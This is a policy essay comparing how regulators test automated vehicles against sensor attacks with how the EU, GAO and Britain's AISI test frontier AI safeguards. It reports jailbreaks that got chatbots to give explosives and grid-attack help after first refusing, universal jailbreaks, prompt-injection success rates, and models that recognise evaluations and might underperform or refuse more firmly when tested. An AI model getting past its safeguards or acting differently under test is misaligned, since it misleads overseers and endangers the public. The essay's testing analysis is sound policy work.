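Vehicle authorities have test tracks, trained inspectors and the power to refuse approval, so they could attack a car's sensors before it goes on sale. The UN track tests for automated driving instead use ordinary traffic situations. Much of the evidence on how cars perform when their sensors are attacked comes from university researchers, who until recently tested mostly laboratory neural networks.

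### The required tests

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, the level 3 functions that drive a car on motorways while the driver looks away. UNECE requires an audit of the maker's documents, tests on a closed track and a drive on public roads. On the track, the car must stay in its lane, avoid stationary cars, motorcycles and pedestrians, and cope with vehicles that cut in front of it. It must also not brake hard for something harmless, such as a manhole lid. The authority chooses the speeds and distances and must include difficult combinations, so a maker cannot prepare for one known run.

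None of these track tests involves deceiving the car's sensors. Test targets are meant to be realistic, so a dummy pedestrian must look like a person to the sensors, and any substitute for a real vehicle must have comparable characteristics. The hardest cases for the sensors are ones that can occur without an attacker. Authorities may use vehicles that reflect radar poorly, for instance because of plastic bodywork, and may add a check on faded or hidden lane markings.

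The fault tests are closer to an attack. Inspectors feed false signals into the system to imitate a broken component and watch how the car reacts. They have to do this for at least one component, but UNECE forbids testing several failures at once, so these tests cannot imitate an attack on the camera and the lidar together.

On public roads, the car must obey speed limits and respond to road signs at least three times. This tests whether a car without faults can read the signs on a route the authority chooses. UNECE describes all these tests as a minimum, so an authority worried about altered signs could add a test for them, but the Regulation doesn't require it. The Regulation treats cyber security under a separate heading. According to a proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, that heading comes from Regulation 155, under which the authority tests only a sample of the maker's protections. Euro NCAP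 also rates new cars for buyers, but its tests are not compulsory, and a maker can sell a car with a poor rating.

### The new rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that use type approval, and a global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. Each country in that agreement is expected to start adopting the rules at home, but may decline if it explains why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

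According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks. Makers still have to test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The global rules also contain cyber security requirements, which the UN's cyber security group has reviewed. But with so few fixed tests, whether a driverless car is tested against attacks that deceive its sensors before approval will probably depend on what its maker puts in the safety case and what the authority asks to see.

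This approach suits driverless cars because a car driving itself through a city meets far more situations than any list of tests could cover. Its drawback, as with Regulation 155, is that two makers can satisfy the rule with very different evidence. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them a beginning, not "definitive validation" of the technology.

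### Altered signs in front of real cars

The stop sign that a network read as a 45 mph limit came from experiments by Eykholt and co-authors (2018). Related work that year aimed to make a network miss the sign altogether. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the original success rate of that attack as 63.5%, but only 18.9% when the researchers computed the pattern on one network and showed it to another. The second figure is more relevant to cars on sale, because carmakers normally keep their networks secret. An attacker therefore has to compute a pattern on a public network and hope that it also works on the car.

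*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions, and claimed to be the first to show this for a commercial system. Later studies also tried attacks on commercial cars, but Wang and colleagues found only two that used printed patches or posters. Each tested a single car model, which one of the studies did not identify. A result from one car is weak evidence about others, which may use different cameras, networks and training data.

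Wang and colleagues therefore tested four recent models, from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States, with a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. For each pair they tried three published attacks, each computed on two public networks, giving 30 combinations. They ran each combination three times on a rooftop car park, in sunshine and at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. In all five pairs, the car recognised the unaltered sign every time.

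| Attack | Average success reported when the pattern moved to another network | Combinations that worked on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car on all three runs. The laboratory figures did not predict which attack would work. FTE, which had the best record on research networks and had previously fooled a commercial car, failed on all four, while RP₂, with the worst record, hid a stop sign every time in one combination.

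Three runs are too few to measure the success rate of any one combination. An attack that worked half the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. Any one of the 28 failures could therefore be luck, but most of them very probably were not. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because they counted all sales of the five brands their four cars came from, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

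The test may also make the cars look safer than they are. The researchers used published attacks, and when one failed on a car, they did not adapt it to that car. Full adversarial testing would include that step, and a determined attacker could do it with a rented car.

### A car that remembers signs

Memory may explain part of the gap between laboratory networks and products. Wang and colleagues parked each car in front of a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars store a sign's type and position until they have passed it, so an attempt to hide a sign fails if the car recognises the sign even once.

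A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the car has *n* separate chances to read the sign and that an attack works with probability *q* each time, independently of the others. The probability of hiding a real sign throughout is

*H* = *qⁿ*,

while the probability of making a false sign appear at least once is

*A* = 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*.

Remembering detected signs protects a car against attacks that hide real signs but makes it more vulnerable to attacks that create false ones. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign on each approach. An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time must work all ten times, so it succeeds in only about 35% of approaches. An attack that creates a false sign 10% of the time has to work only once, so it succeeds in about 65%.

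Researchers had usually averaged an attack's success over many images or distances, which hides this difference. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for memory, the reported success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

Memory cannot fully explain these results, however. The one car that did not remember its stop sign resisted all the attacks, and the car fooled by two of them did remember. Wang and colleagues call memory only one possible major factor, and the cars may also differ in their cameras or in how their makers trained the networks. The road test covered only hiding attacks, so the low overall success rate does not show how well the cars resist false signs, against which a car with a memory may do worse.

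### Newer attacks on cameras and lidar

Later research has produced attacks that a human driver would be less likely to notice than a sticker. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe flickering light that leaves stripes in a camera's image but is invisible to people, and patches that affect sign recognition at night only when a car's headlights shine on them. Another attack, also tested physically, uses posters designed to blend into the road surface to make camera-based systems detect obstacles that are not there. Gupta and Passerone also cite an object that misled seven lidar detection models when placed in a scene.

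*Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2025) found that even models combining cameras with lidar showed "limited resilience" to attack. The project, which had funding from the US Department of Transportation, tested models that turn views from several cameras, in some cases together with lidar, into a single map of the surroundings seen from above. Attacks often carried over from one model to another. In one simulated case, the attack made another car invisible to the system, which then drove into it.

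Xie and colleagues worked with research models and a driving simulator, so their results may overstate the danger to cars on sale, as the earlier sign experiments did. But the protection that Wang and colleagues found for signs may not help much here. A car can safely keep a stop sign in memory because the sign stays where it is, but it has to keep detecting other vehicles and pedestrians as they move. Combining sensors may not help either if the attack is designed to fool them all. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 3D-printed object went undetected by camera and lidar at the same time.

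### Errors in both directions

Tests of several commercial cars provided evidence against confident claims of both robustness and fragility, which little had contradicted before. One car missed its stop sign on every run of two attacks, so a carmaker would have been wrong to argue that attackers could not fool a network they had never seen. Using the laboratory average of 51.6% as a forecast for cars on sale would have been wrong for 28 of the 30 combinations.

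The same caution applies to general-purpose AI. A jailbreak that works on a bare model may fail against a chatbot with filters and account checks. A product can also add weaknesses that tests of the model would miss, for example by letting the model read emails from strangers. Anyone reporting a robustness result should therefore state whether it concerns the model or the finished product.

Voluntary testing also leaves the public with incomplete information. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the maker of the affected car but, under their agreement with the companies, did not disclose the model. They named five possible models and had tested four of them. Withholding the model protects drivers from people who might copy the attack, but owners of the five models cannot tell whether the finding applies to their car. If an approval authority had run the test, it could have required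 a repair before sale while keeping the details secret.

Regulators could reasonably reply that road deaths have many ordinary causes, and that testing whether a car stops for a pedestrian may save more lives than testing whether it can read a tampered sign. To show why robust vision matters, Gupta and Passerone cite two fatal crashes, one in Florida with a Tesla on Autopilot and one in Arizona with an Uber test car, but both were accidents rather than attacks. If perception attacks have killed few people or none, which is plausible, regulators may have been right to put ordinary hazards first.

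The strength of the reply depends partly on whether a crash report would reveal an attack. A sticker does not damage the car's computers, and someone could remove it before investigators arrive. Reporting rules may not help much either. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposal that would make driverless car companies report any cyber security threat to a safety-relevant control unit, one of the small computers that run the car. An altered sign does not affect that unit, so a company could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report the sign under that heading. The lack of recorded deaths is therefore only weak evidence that attacks are harmless, although it gives no reason to suspect many unrecorded deaths.

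The past record also comes mostly from cars with a driver who could catch such mistakes. In the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, a successful attack only removed a sign from a display. The same attack could have worse results in a driverless car, even if attackers were no more common.

Regulators could test cars under attack without giving up pedestrian tests or starting a large new programme. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with four borrowed or rented cars in an empty car park. An authority that already takes a car to a test track could also put up a few altered signs there, including false ones. It would need to change the patterns for each approval so that carmakers could not train their networks on them.

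## Required adversarial testing of frontier AI

Vehicle authorities don't have to check whether someone can deceive a car's sensors. EU law does require developers of the most capable AI models to test them under attack, but the developers largely decide how hard the testers should try and how much resistance is enough.

### What the AI Act and the Code require

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". Developers can do this testing themselves, and the provision does not specify what happens if an attack succeeds.

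*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives most of the detail on adversarial testing in its chapter on safety and security. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. The more a developer's case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it. For example, a developer must test its filters extensively if it argues that they will stop a capable model from helping with a weapon, but needs little testing of them if it argues that the model lacks the chemistry knowledge to help.

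Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it in the developer's risk scenarios. Because the developer writes those scenarios, it also sets the minimum skill required of testers. If the scenarios include only an amateur working for a weekend, the testers need only match what that amateur could do.

The Code also requires qualified, independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second applies if the model is at least as safe as an existing "safe reference model".

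The second exception is broad because the reference can be a model whose safeguards nobody has attacked. Any model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve, provided that the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, create no materially different risk scenario, and have no known difference that materially increases the risk. Benchmark scores are a sensible way to identify models too weak to do much harm, but they measure ability and reveal little about resistance to jailbreaks.

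| Aspect of the test | What the Code provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Enough time to do the work competently, with 20 business days as an example | How many people attack the safeguards, and for how many hours |
| Skill | Examples of suitable qualifications, such as a PhD or three years' relevant work | How capable an attacker the testers must match |
| Access | "Adequate" access, where appropriate including a version with the fewest safeguards | What is adequate for a particular test |
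| Pass mark | Safeguards that are "sufficiently robust", and the developer's own acceptance criteria | How long a safeguard must hold, and against whom |

The Code is more specific about theft. It requires developers to protect an unreleased model's parameters against outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attempt. It has no similar description of the people who might jailbreak a model, although it could have included one.

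After release, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are useful because outside evaluators often get too little access to do rigorous work. The Code's requirements can also be used to assess companies that have not signed it. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with these requirements. The eight include DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which are not on the European Commission's list of signatories.

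The United States has made testing voluntary for developers. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for testing, before release, whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. President Trump had ordered the framework in June. A high score would show that a model needs good safeguards, but not whether its safeguards would stop a criminal from using it for an attack.

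### What GAO's covert test measured

GAO's test of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT came closer to testing safeguards, because the investigators used the products much as an attacker would. According to MeriTalk, they chose the four products using survey and web traffic data and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The whole audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. GAO published the results on 18 November.

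Refusals slowed the investigators but did not stop them. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* recounts that both chatbots in the explosives scenario refused at first and later gave the information. One of the two chatbots in the grid scenario also refused to give some details before supplying them. The investigators then built plans from the answers, outside sources and their own experience. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and site visits, and outside experts told them the explosives would work and the grid attack would have an effect. For safety, GAO changed some checks and did not try every instruction.

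The companies' monitoring seems to have been of little use during the test. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. An attacker who had saved the answers would still have them. Late detection might still help the police prevent an attack, but only if the company contacted them.

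The safeguards handled many requests well, according to the companies. GAO's Kevin Walsh said that one company had reviewed more than 300 prompts with the agency and counted about a third of the answers as harmless, a third as refusals, and the rest as steering the user towards something less dangerous. According to FedScoop, OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and found that three (less than 1%) fell short of its policies. These figures describe how a chatbot usually behaves, but an attacker can discard the refusals and keep the few answers that help. GAO therefore judged the safeguards by whether investigators got the information they wanted.

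OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT supplied from what the investigators had added. The objection is serious because skilled investigators might have produced much of a plan without a chatbot. A required test could address this by giving a control group the same task, time and ordinary internet access, but no chatbot. Comparing the two groups would show how much the chatbot had helped. The comparison would also catch plans built from answers that look harmless one at a time, which scoring each answer separately would miss.

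Because GAO did not publish its prompts, Anthropic had to ask for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. Publishing the prompts would also have helped attackers, but a testing body can share them privately with the developer. Wang and colleagues similarly told a carmaker in private that its car could miss an altered stop sign.

OpenAI's later check on GPT-6 Astra was not independently verified, and the company only replayed old requests. A real attacker would have changed the requests after meeting more refusals. The replay shows that Astra handles those particular requests better, but not that the investigators would have failed if they had started again.

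### How long safeguards hold

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models from several companies since November 2023, so its results give some idea of change over time. In May 2024 it reported that four unnamed chatbots gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers made each simple attack five times in a row (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*).

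The number of attempts has a large effect on such a figure. Suppose that an attack works on 40% of attempts, independently each time, and that one success in five tries counts as a failure of the safeguard. The safeguard then fails in

1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵ ≈ 92%

of cases. With one try allowed, the same safeguard and the same attack would give 40%. A success rate therefore means little unless the testers also report how many attempts they made.

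AISI has since measured how much work an expert needs to break a safeguard. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) says the time rose from minutes to several hours.

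That is a large improvement in six months, though from a very low level, and it shows that safeguards can be made stronger. Several hours of an expert's time is still a small obstacle for anyone planning a serious attack, and the expert can pass the jailbreak to people with no skill. The gain applied only to certain models and kinds of request, so a buyer could not assume that another company's chatbot, or the same chatbot on another subject, was equally well protected.

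Some of the strongest safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested one set in *Constitutional Classifiers*. People attacked a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak that got answers as detailed as those of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions. An improved version increased refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points, though it required almost 24% more computing.

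Anthropic then invited the public to attack an improved version for about a week in February 2025. Four people got past all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two tests involved different versions and rules, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, a developer that had stopped after the first test could have sincerely claimed more robustness than was found when a larger group attacked. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which suggests that human hours may not remain a good measure of an attacker's effort.

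Defences often look stronger than they are because researchers test them against attacks that weren't designed to beat them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human red-teaming, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

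Wang and colleagues found that published attacks on road signs usually failed against real cars. The laboratory tests had exaggerated the danger, perhaps because they left out the rest of the car, such as its memory. Adaptive attacks on language-model defences, by contrast, did far better than the original tests had suggested. Those tests had exaggerated the protection, perhaps because they didn't include an attacker who responded to the defences. A regulator who wants a realistic result needs to test the complete product against an attacker who adapts to it.

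### Products that recognise a test

A product can pass an official test by behaving differently during the test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. It did so partly from the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is running on rollers in a laboratory. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

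Official laboratory tests missed this discrepancy for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found it when they put measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The EU has since added a road test to its emissions rules, so a car now has to perform well in conditions that are much harder to tell apart from normal driving.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because its training data includes many examples of both. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether records of conversations and tasks came from an evaluation or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for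 people. Models have improved much since then, so the gap may have closed.

A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, the results could mislead in two ways. The model might hide a dangerous ability, which would make strong safeguards seem unnecessary, or refuse more firmly than usual, which would make its safeguards seem stronger than they are. Samwald and colleagues deal mainly with hidden ability. They list a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a possible source of risk, and require testers to minimise the chance that it deliberately underperforms. The Code also requires testers to ensure their results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test, which should cover unusually firm refusals too.

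Even if the model can't detect a test, the company may know about it. A developer can easily identify an evaluator who uses an account it supplied, and could apply stricter filters to that account. There is no evidence that any AI company has done this, but few people suspected Volkswagen before 2015. GAO avoided the problem by testing without the companies' knowledge. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, replied that the paid American accounts the investigators used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones, and that it doesn't moderate all accounts the same way. If so, a covert test should use several kinds of account, because attackers will choose whichever gets the weakest checks.

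Covert testing cannot fully hide a test from the model. Few ordinary users ask how to attack a power station, so a model might reasonably classify anyone who does as an evaluator. Testers can make their conversations more like recorded cases of real misuse. If the developer shares suitably anonymised data, testers can also compare the model's refusal rate in the test with its rate for similar requests from the public. A large difference would be a warning that the model behaves differently when tested, much like the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions.

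### How a required test could work

The experience of cars and chatbots suggests a test in five steps:

1. The developer states what its safeguards should withstand. For example, three skilled people with ordinary accounts should fail to get usable help with a biological weapon in 20 working days.
2. The regulator chooses testers from an approved list. The developer pays for them but cannot select or dismiss them.
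3. The testers attack the product that customers use and change their methods whenever one fails. They also ask harmless questions on the same subject, so that a chatbot cannot pass by refusing everything.
4. If the testers succeed, they give the details privately to the developer. The developer makes repairs, and other testers try again.
5. The regulator publishes the claim, the hours spent and the result. A product that fails again loses the relevant ability, or goes off sale, until it passes.

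Independence matters most in choosing the testers. The Code bars outside evaluators from depending financially on the developer, but the developer still selects them and only has to explain its choice. An evaluator who hopes to get the next contract has some reason not to find too many vulnerabilities. The vehicle rules have a similar weakness, because carmakers choose their own testers.

Testing the finished product also goes beyond current EU requirements. Article 55 refers to "the model", and the Code covers models rather than the systems built on them, although developers must take foreseeable features of those systems into account. Test results for the model alone may not hold for a product, which can add protections and weaknesses. A developer that sells its model through a chatbot and a programming interface needs to test each separately, because their safeguards may differ.

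Some testing of the model without its safeguards is still necessary. The Code requires the developer to compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when its abilities are fully elicited. The difference shows how much the safeguards reduce the risk. A model's refusal to help with a weapon matters little if it couldn't help anyway, but if it could, people need to know how much safety depends on the filters. If anyone can download the model, testers should also try to remove the safeguards by further training, since an attacker can spend as long as they like doing the same.

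Developers do not always have to repeat a test when somebody finds a better attack. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the case for releasing it, it must complete a new risk assessment before offering the changed version. For its most capable models, it must normally also send the AI Office an updated report every six months, but it can skip that update if the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed. A better attack can weaken a safeguard without any change to the model. For example, AISI's technique of February 2026 could have defeated products that had passed every test in January.

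A broader provision partly covers this situation by requiring the developer to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for release no longer holds. But the developer judges whether those grounds exist, and should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". Regulation 155 uses a similarly vague phrase for carmakers. A firmer rule would require a new test within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, after the AI Office tells developers about a serious new attack.

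AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a rule that banned any product with a known jailbreak would have banned all of them. Instead, a product fails if testers break it with less effort than its developer claimed they would need, and the regulator can set a higher minimum effort for more dangerous abilities. Vehicle approval does not tie the verdict to the result of an attack in this way. In the EU, the AI Office could use its existing powers to order repairs or restrict a model, although a company might argue in court that falling short of its own claim does not in itself breach Article 55.

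### What a pass is worth

Sceptics can reasonably say that a passed test proves little, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose that skilled testers find jailbreaks at an average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that they find none in *T* hours is

*P* = *e*^(−*λT*).

This falls to 5% when *λ* is about 3/*T*. Three testers who each work 20 eight-hour days spend 480 hours. If they find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as one jailbreak every 160 hours, at 95% confidence. If equally skilled attackers spend 5,000 hours on the product after its release, they could find about 31 jailbreaks.

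The calculation is crude because it treats all testers as equally skilled and assumes that they don't improve with practice. But it shows that a pass supports only a narrow claim about how the safeguard holds up against a certain amount of effort, so a regulator should publish the hours of testing with the verdict and avoid words such as "secure". A failure is much more informative because it produces a working jailbreak, which proves that the safeguard can fail and gives the developer something to repair. Even if no product ever passed convincingly, the tests would still expose claims that a few days of work can disprove.

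Another objection is that developers will train their models on the test. If a regulator publishes a fixed set of 500 forbidden requests, companies can teach their models to refuse those 500 and change little else. Adaptive testing reduces this problem because the testers invent new attacks each time. The regulator can publish the method, the time allowed and the kinds of harm, but keep the successful prompts private until developers have fixed the weaknesses. Outsiders would then be less able to check the regulator's work, so a second group of testers could confirm a sample of the results under the same secrecy.

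Some training on test results is welcome. If a developer teaches its model to resist the jailbreaks that testers found, fewer attackers will be able to use them. But a better score on those same jailbreaks would not prove that the model has become more robust in general.

Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. Three expert testers working for 20 days at an assumed fee of €1,500 a day each would cost €90,000 for one kind of harm, or €360,000 for separate tests of all four risks that the Code specifies. Large developers would barely notice this expense, but a small one might, especially if it had to repeat the tests several times a year. As GAO has pointed out, safeguards also need continuous development and significant resources to maintain, so a small developer that failed the test might struggle more to pay for fixing its safeguards than for the test itself.

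The Code's relief for small companies helps less than it could. They can write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations. They can also avoid those evaluations by showing that their model is similar to a safe reference model, but this requires detailed knowledge of the reference model. Developers automatically meet that requirement for their own earlier models. For another company's model, they are sure to meet it only if they have all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. This exemption therefore favours established developers with a series of older models over a newcomer with only one model.

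A regulator could reduce the burden on small companies without exempting them from adversarial testing altogether. It could base the fee on turnover and start with the products that have the most users or the most dangerous abilities. A company that builds on another developer's model could rely on that developer's test for whatever it left unchanged. If it added an email reader and its own filter, testers would only need to attack those parts and check whether they weaken the original safeguards.

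## Attackers on the road and attackers online

How demanding a security test is depends on the likely attacker. Twenty days of work by three skilled testers is a strong test against a bored teenager but a weak one against a well-funded criminal group. An attacker model therefore specifies who attacks and with what aim, access, knowledge, equipment and time. A comparison between cars and AI also has to cover the attacker's risk of arrest and the number of vehicles, users or requests that one successful attack affects. Road and online attackers differ most on these two points.

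*Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) suggests that vehicle engineers may need to write down what kind of attacker they have in mind. An amateur with borrowed tools, a criminal and a government agent have different intentions and abilities, so they threaten a car in different ways.

### Four attackers

| | Alters a road sign | Spoofs a lidar | Jailbreaks a hosted model | Plants a prompt injection |
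|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Make cars misread the sign | Make a car detect a false object or miss a real one | Get help that the developer withholds | Turn someone else's assistant against its user |
| **Access** | The sign | A clear line to the sensor | An ordinary account | Any text the model will read |
| **Knowledge** | How to compute a pattern that works on an unseen network | How the sensor times and processes its pulses | None for a copied prompt, a lot for a new one | What the assistant can read and do |
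| **Equipment** | Computer and printer | Laser and fast electronics | Computer or phone | Computer or phone |
| **Time** | Weeks or months to design, minutes to place | Probably months to build, then time beside the road | Minutes to months | Minutes to months, then a wait |
| **Exposure to arrest** | Must visit the sign | Must stay near the car | May be abroad, but leaves account records | May be abroad and anonymous |
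| **Reach** | Susceptible cars that pass the sign | Usually one car at a time | Anyone who receives the prompt | Every susceptible assistant that reads the text |

An attacker can alter a sign without touching the car, and some methods leave nothing behind. In one experiment that Gupta and Passerone describe, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80 km/h. A mirror is cheap, but the attacker has to stand nearby on a sunny day. A sticker keeps working after the attacker leaves and can affect every passing car whose network misreads the pattern. But the attacker can't easily choose the victim, and anyone who notices the sticker can report it.

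Spoofing a lidar takes more skill. A lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. If the delay is *t* and the speed of light is *c*, the distance is

*d* = *ct*/2.

A lidar spoofer sends pulses that the sensor registers as its own echoes. An echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds early makes an object seem 15 metres closer, so the attacker's electronics must be accurate to a few nanoseconds to place a false object within a metre of its intended position. Gupta and Passerone also describe the frustum attack, in which the false lidar points stay consistent with the camera's view, so comparing the two sensors may not reveal the attack. The attacker still has to keep the equipment aimed at a moving car, and the deception ends when the pulses stop.

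A user who jailbreaks a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's servers) can work from anywhere. Finding a new jailbreak may take an expert weeks, but another language model, even a smaller one, can do part of the search by writing variations on a prompt. Williams-King and colleagues also cite "universal" attacks that worked on models with a wide range of architectures. Once someone has a working prompt, they can share it with almost no effort.

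Someone who plants a prompt injection doesn't even need an account, but has to wait until an assistant reads the hidden text. The damage depends on how often the assistant follows the text and what it has permission to do. In a test by the AI safety company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. At those rates, an attacker who could make 15 attempts on the assistants of 10,000 people would have about 230 victims even with Argon, which had the best result in the test, and about 9,430 with Nemotron.

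### When the attacker is the customer

Vehicle rules mostly treat the customer as someone to protect. There are exceptions, because an owner may wind back the odometer or cover the camera that monitors the driver's attention. UN Regulation 155 has an entry on evading monitoring systems, and ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse. But a carmaker can normally assume that the driver wants the car to recognize stop signs, while a chatbot developer can't assume that the user wants the safeguards to work.

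How a company learns of failures depends on whether the user is the victim or the attacker. A driver whose car runs a stop sign has good reason to complain to the maker. A victim of prompt injection may also complain, once they notice a missing file. A user who has obtained weapons advice won't report it, so the developer has to find the failure in its own records or hear of it from a researcher.

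It is also hard to tell an attacker from an honest customer, as Anthropic acknowledges in its explanation of the cyber security safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Security professionals routinely break into systems and write exploits with the owner's permission, and a criminal without permission may send the model the same requests. Anthropic therefore blocks such requests until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate. It also blocks some harmless requests, as a safety margin to catch more of the dangerous ones.

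Defending against attackers can make a product worse for legitimate users, but this problem is milder for carmakers than for chatbot developers. A filter against false objects can make a car brake later, but a camera that resists altered signs can still read real signs for every driver. A chatbot developer has to decide which customers to refuse, and an attacker model that describes only a malicious stranger doesn't cover that decision.

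### How vehicle engineers score an attack

ISO/SAE 21434 offers three ways to rate how easily someone could carry out an attack. Engineers can use CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities, or they can judge mainly by the route of the attack, for example whether it works remotely. The third method, attack potential, is the most detailed. It adds up points for five kinds of effort:

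*S* = elapsed time + expertise + knowledge of the item + window of opportunity + equipment.

Elapsed time includes both finding the weakness and developing and applying the attack. Knowledge of the item means information about the particular product, as opposed to general skill. The window of opportunity is the access that the attacker needs to the target. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) reproduces the standard's example values for the first four:

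| Factor | Example points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |

Equipment has its own scale, which starts at 0 for standard tools and rises for specialised or custom-built ones. A low total means the attack is easy. A total of 0 to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

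Dantas and colleagues apply the method to a headlamp. The attacker breaks into the navigation computer through its mobile connection, sends false signals through the car's internal network, and turns off the headlamp at night. Each factor is rated according to the most demanding step of the attack. The attack takes an expert 14 days and requires restricted information, standard equipment and no special access. With the published example values, the sum is 4 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 13, which is just inside the band for high feasibility. They also rate the feasibility as high, but warn that their inputs are only samples and may not reflect reality.

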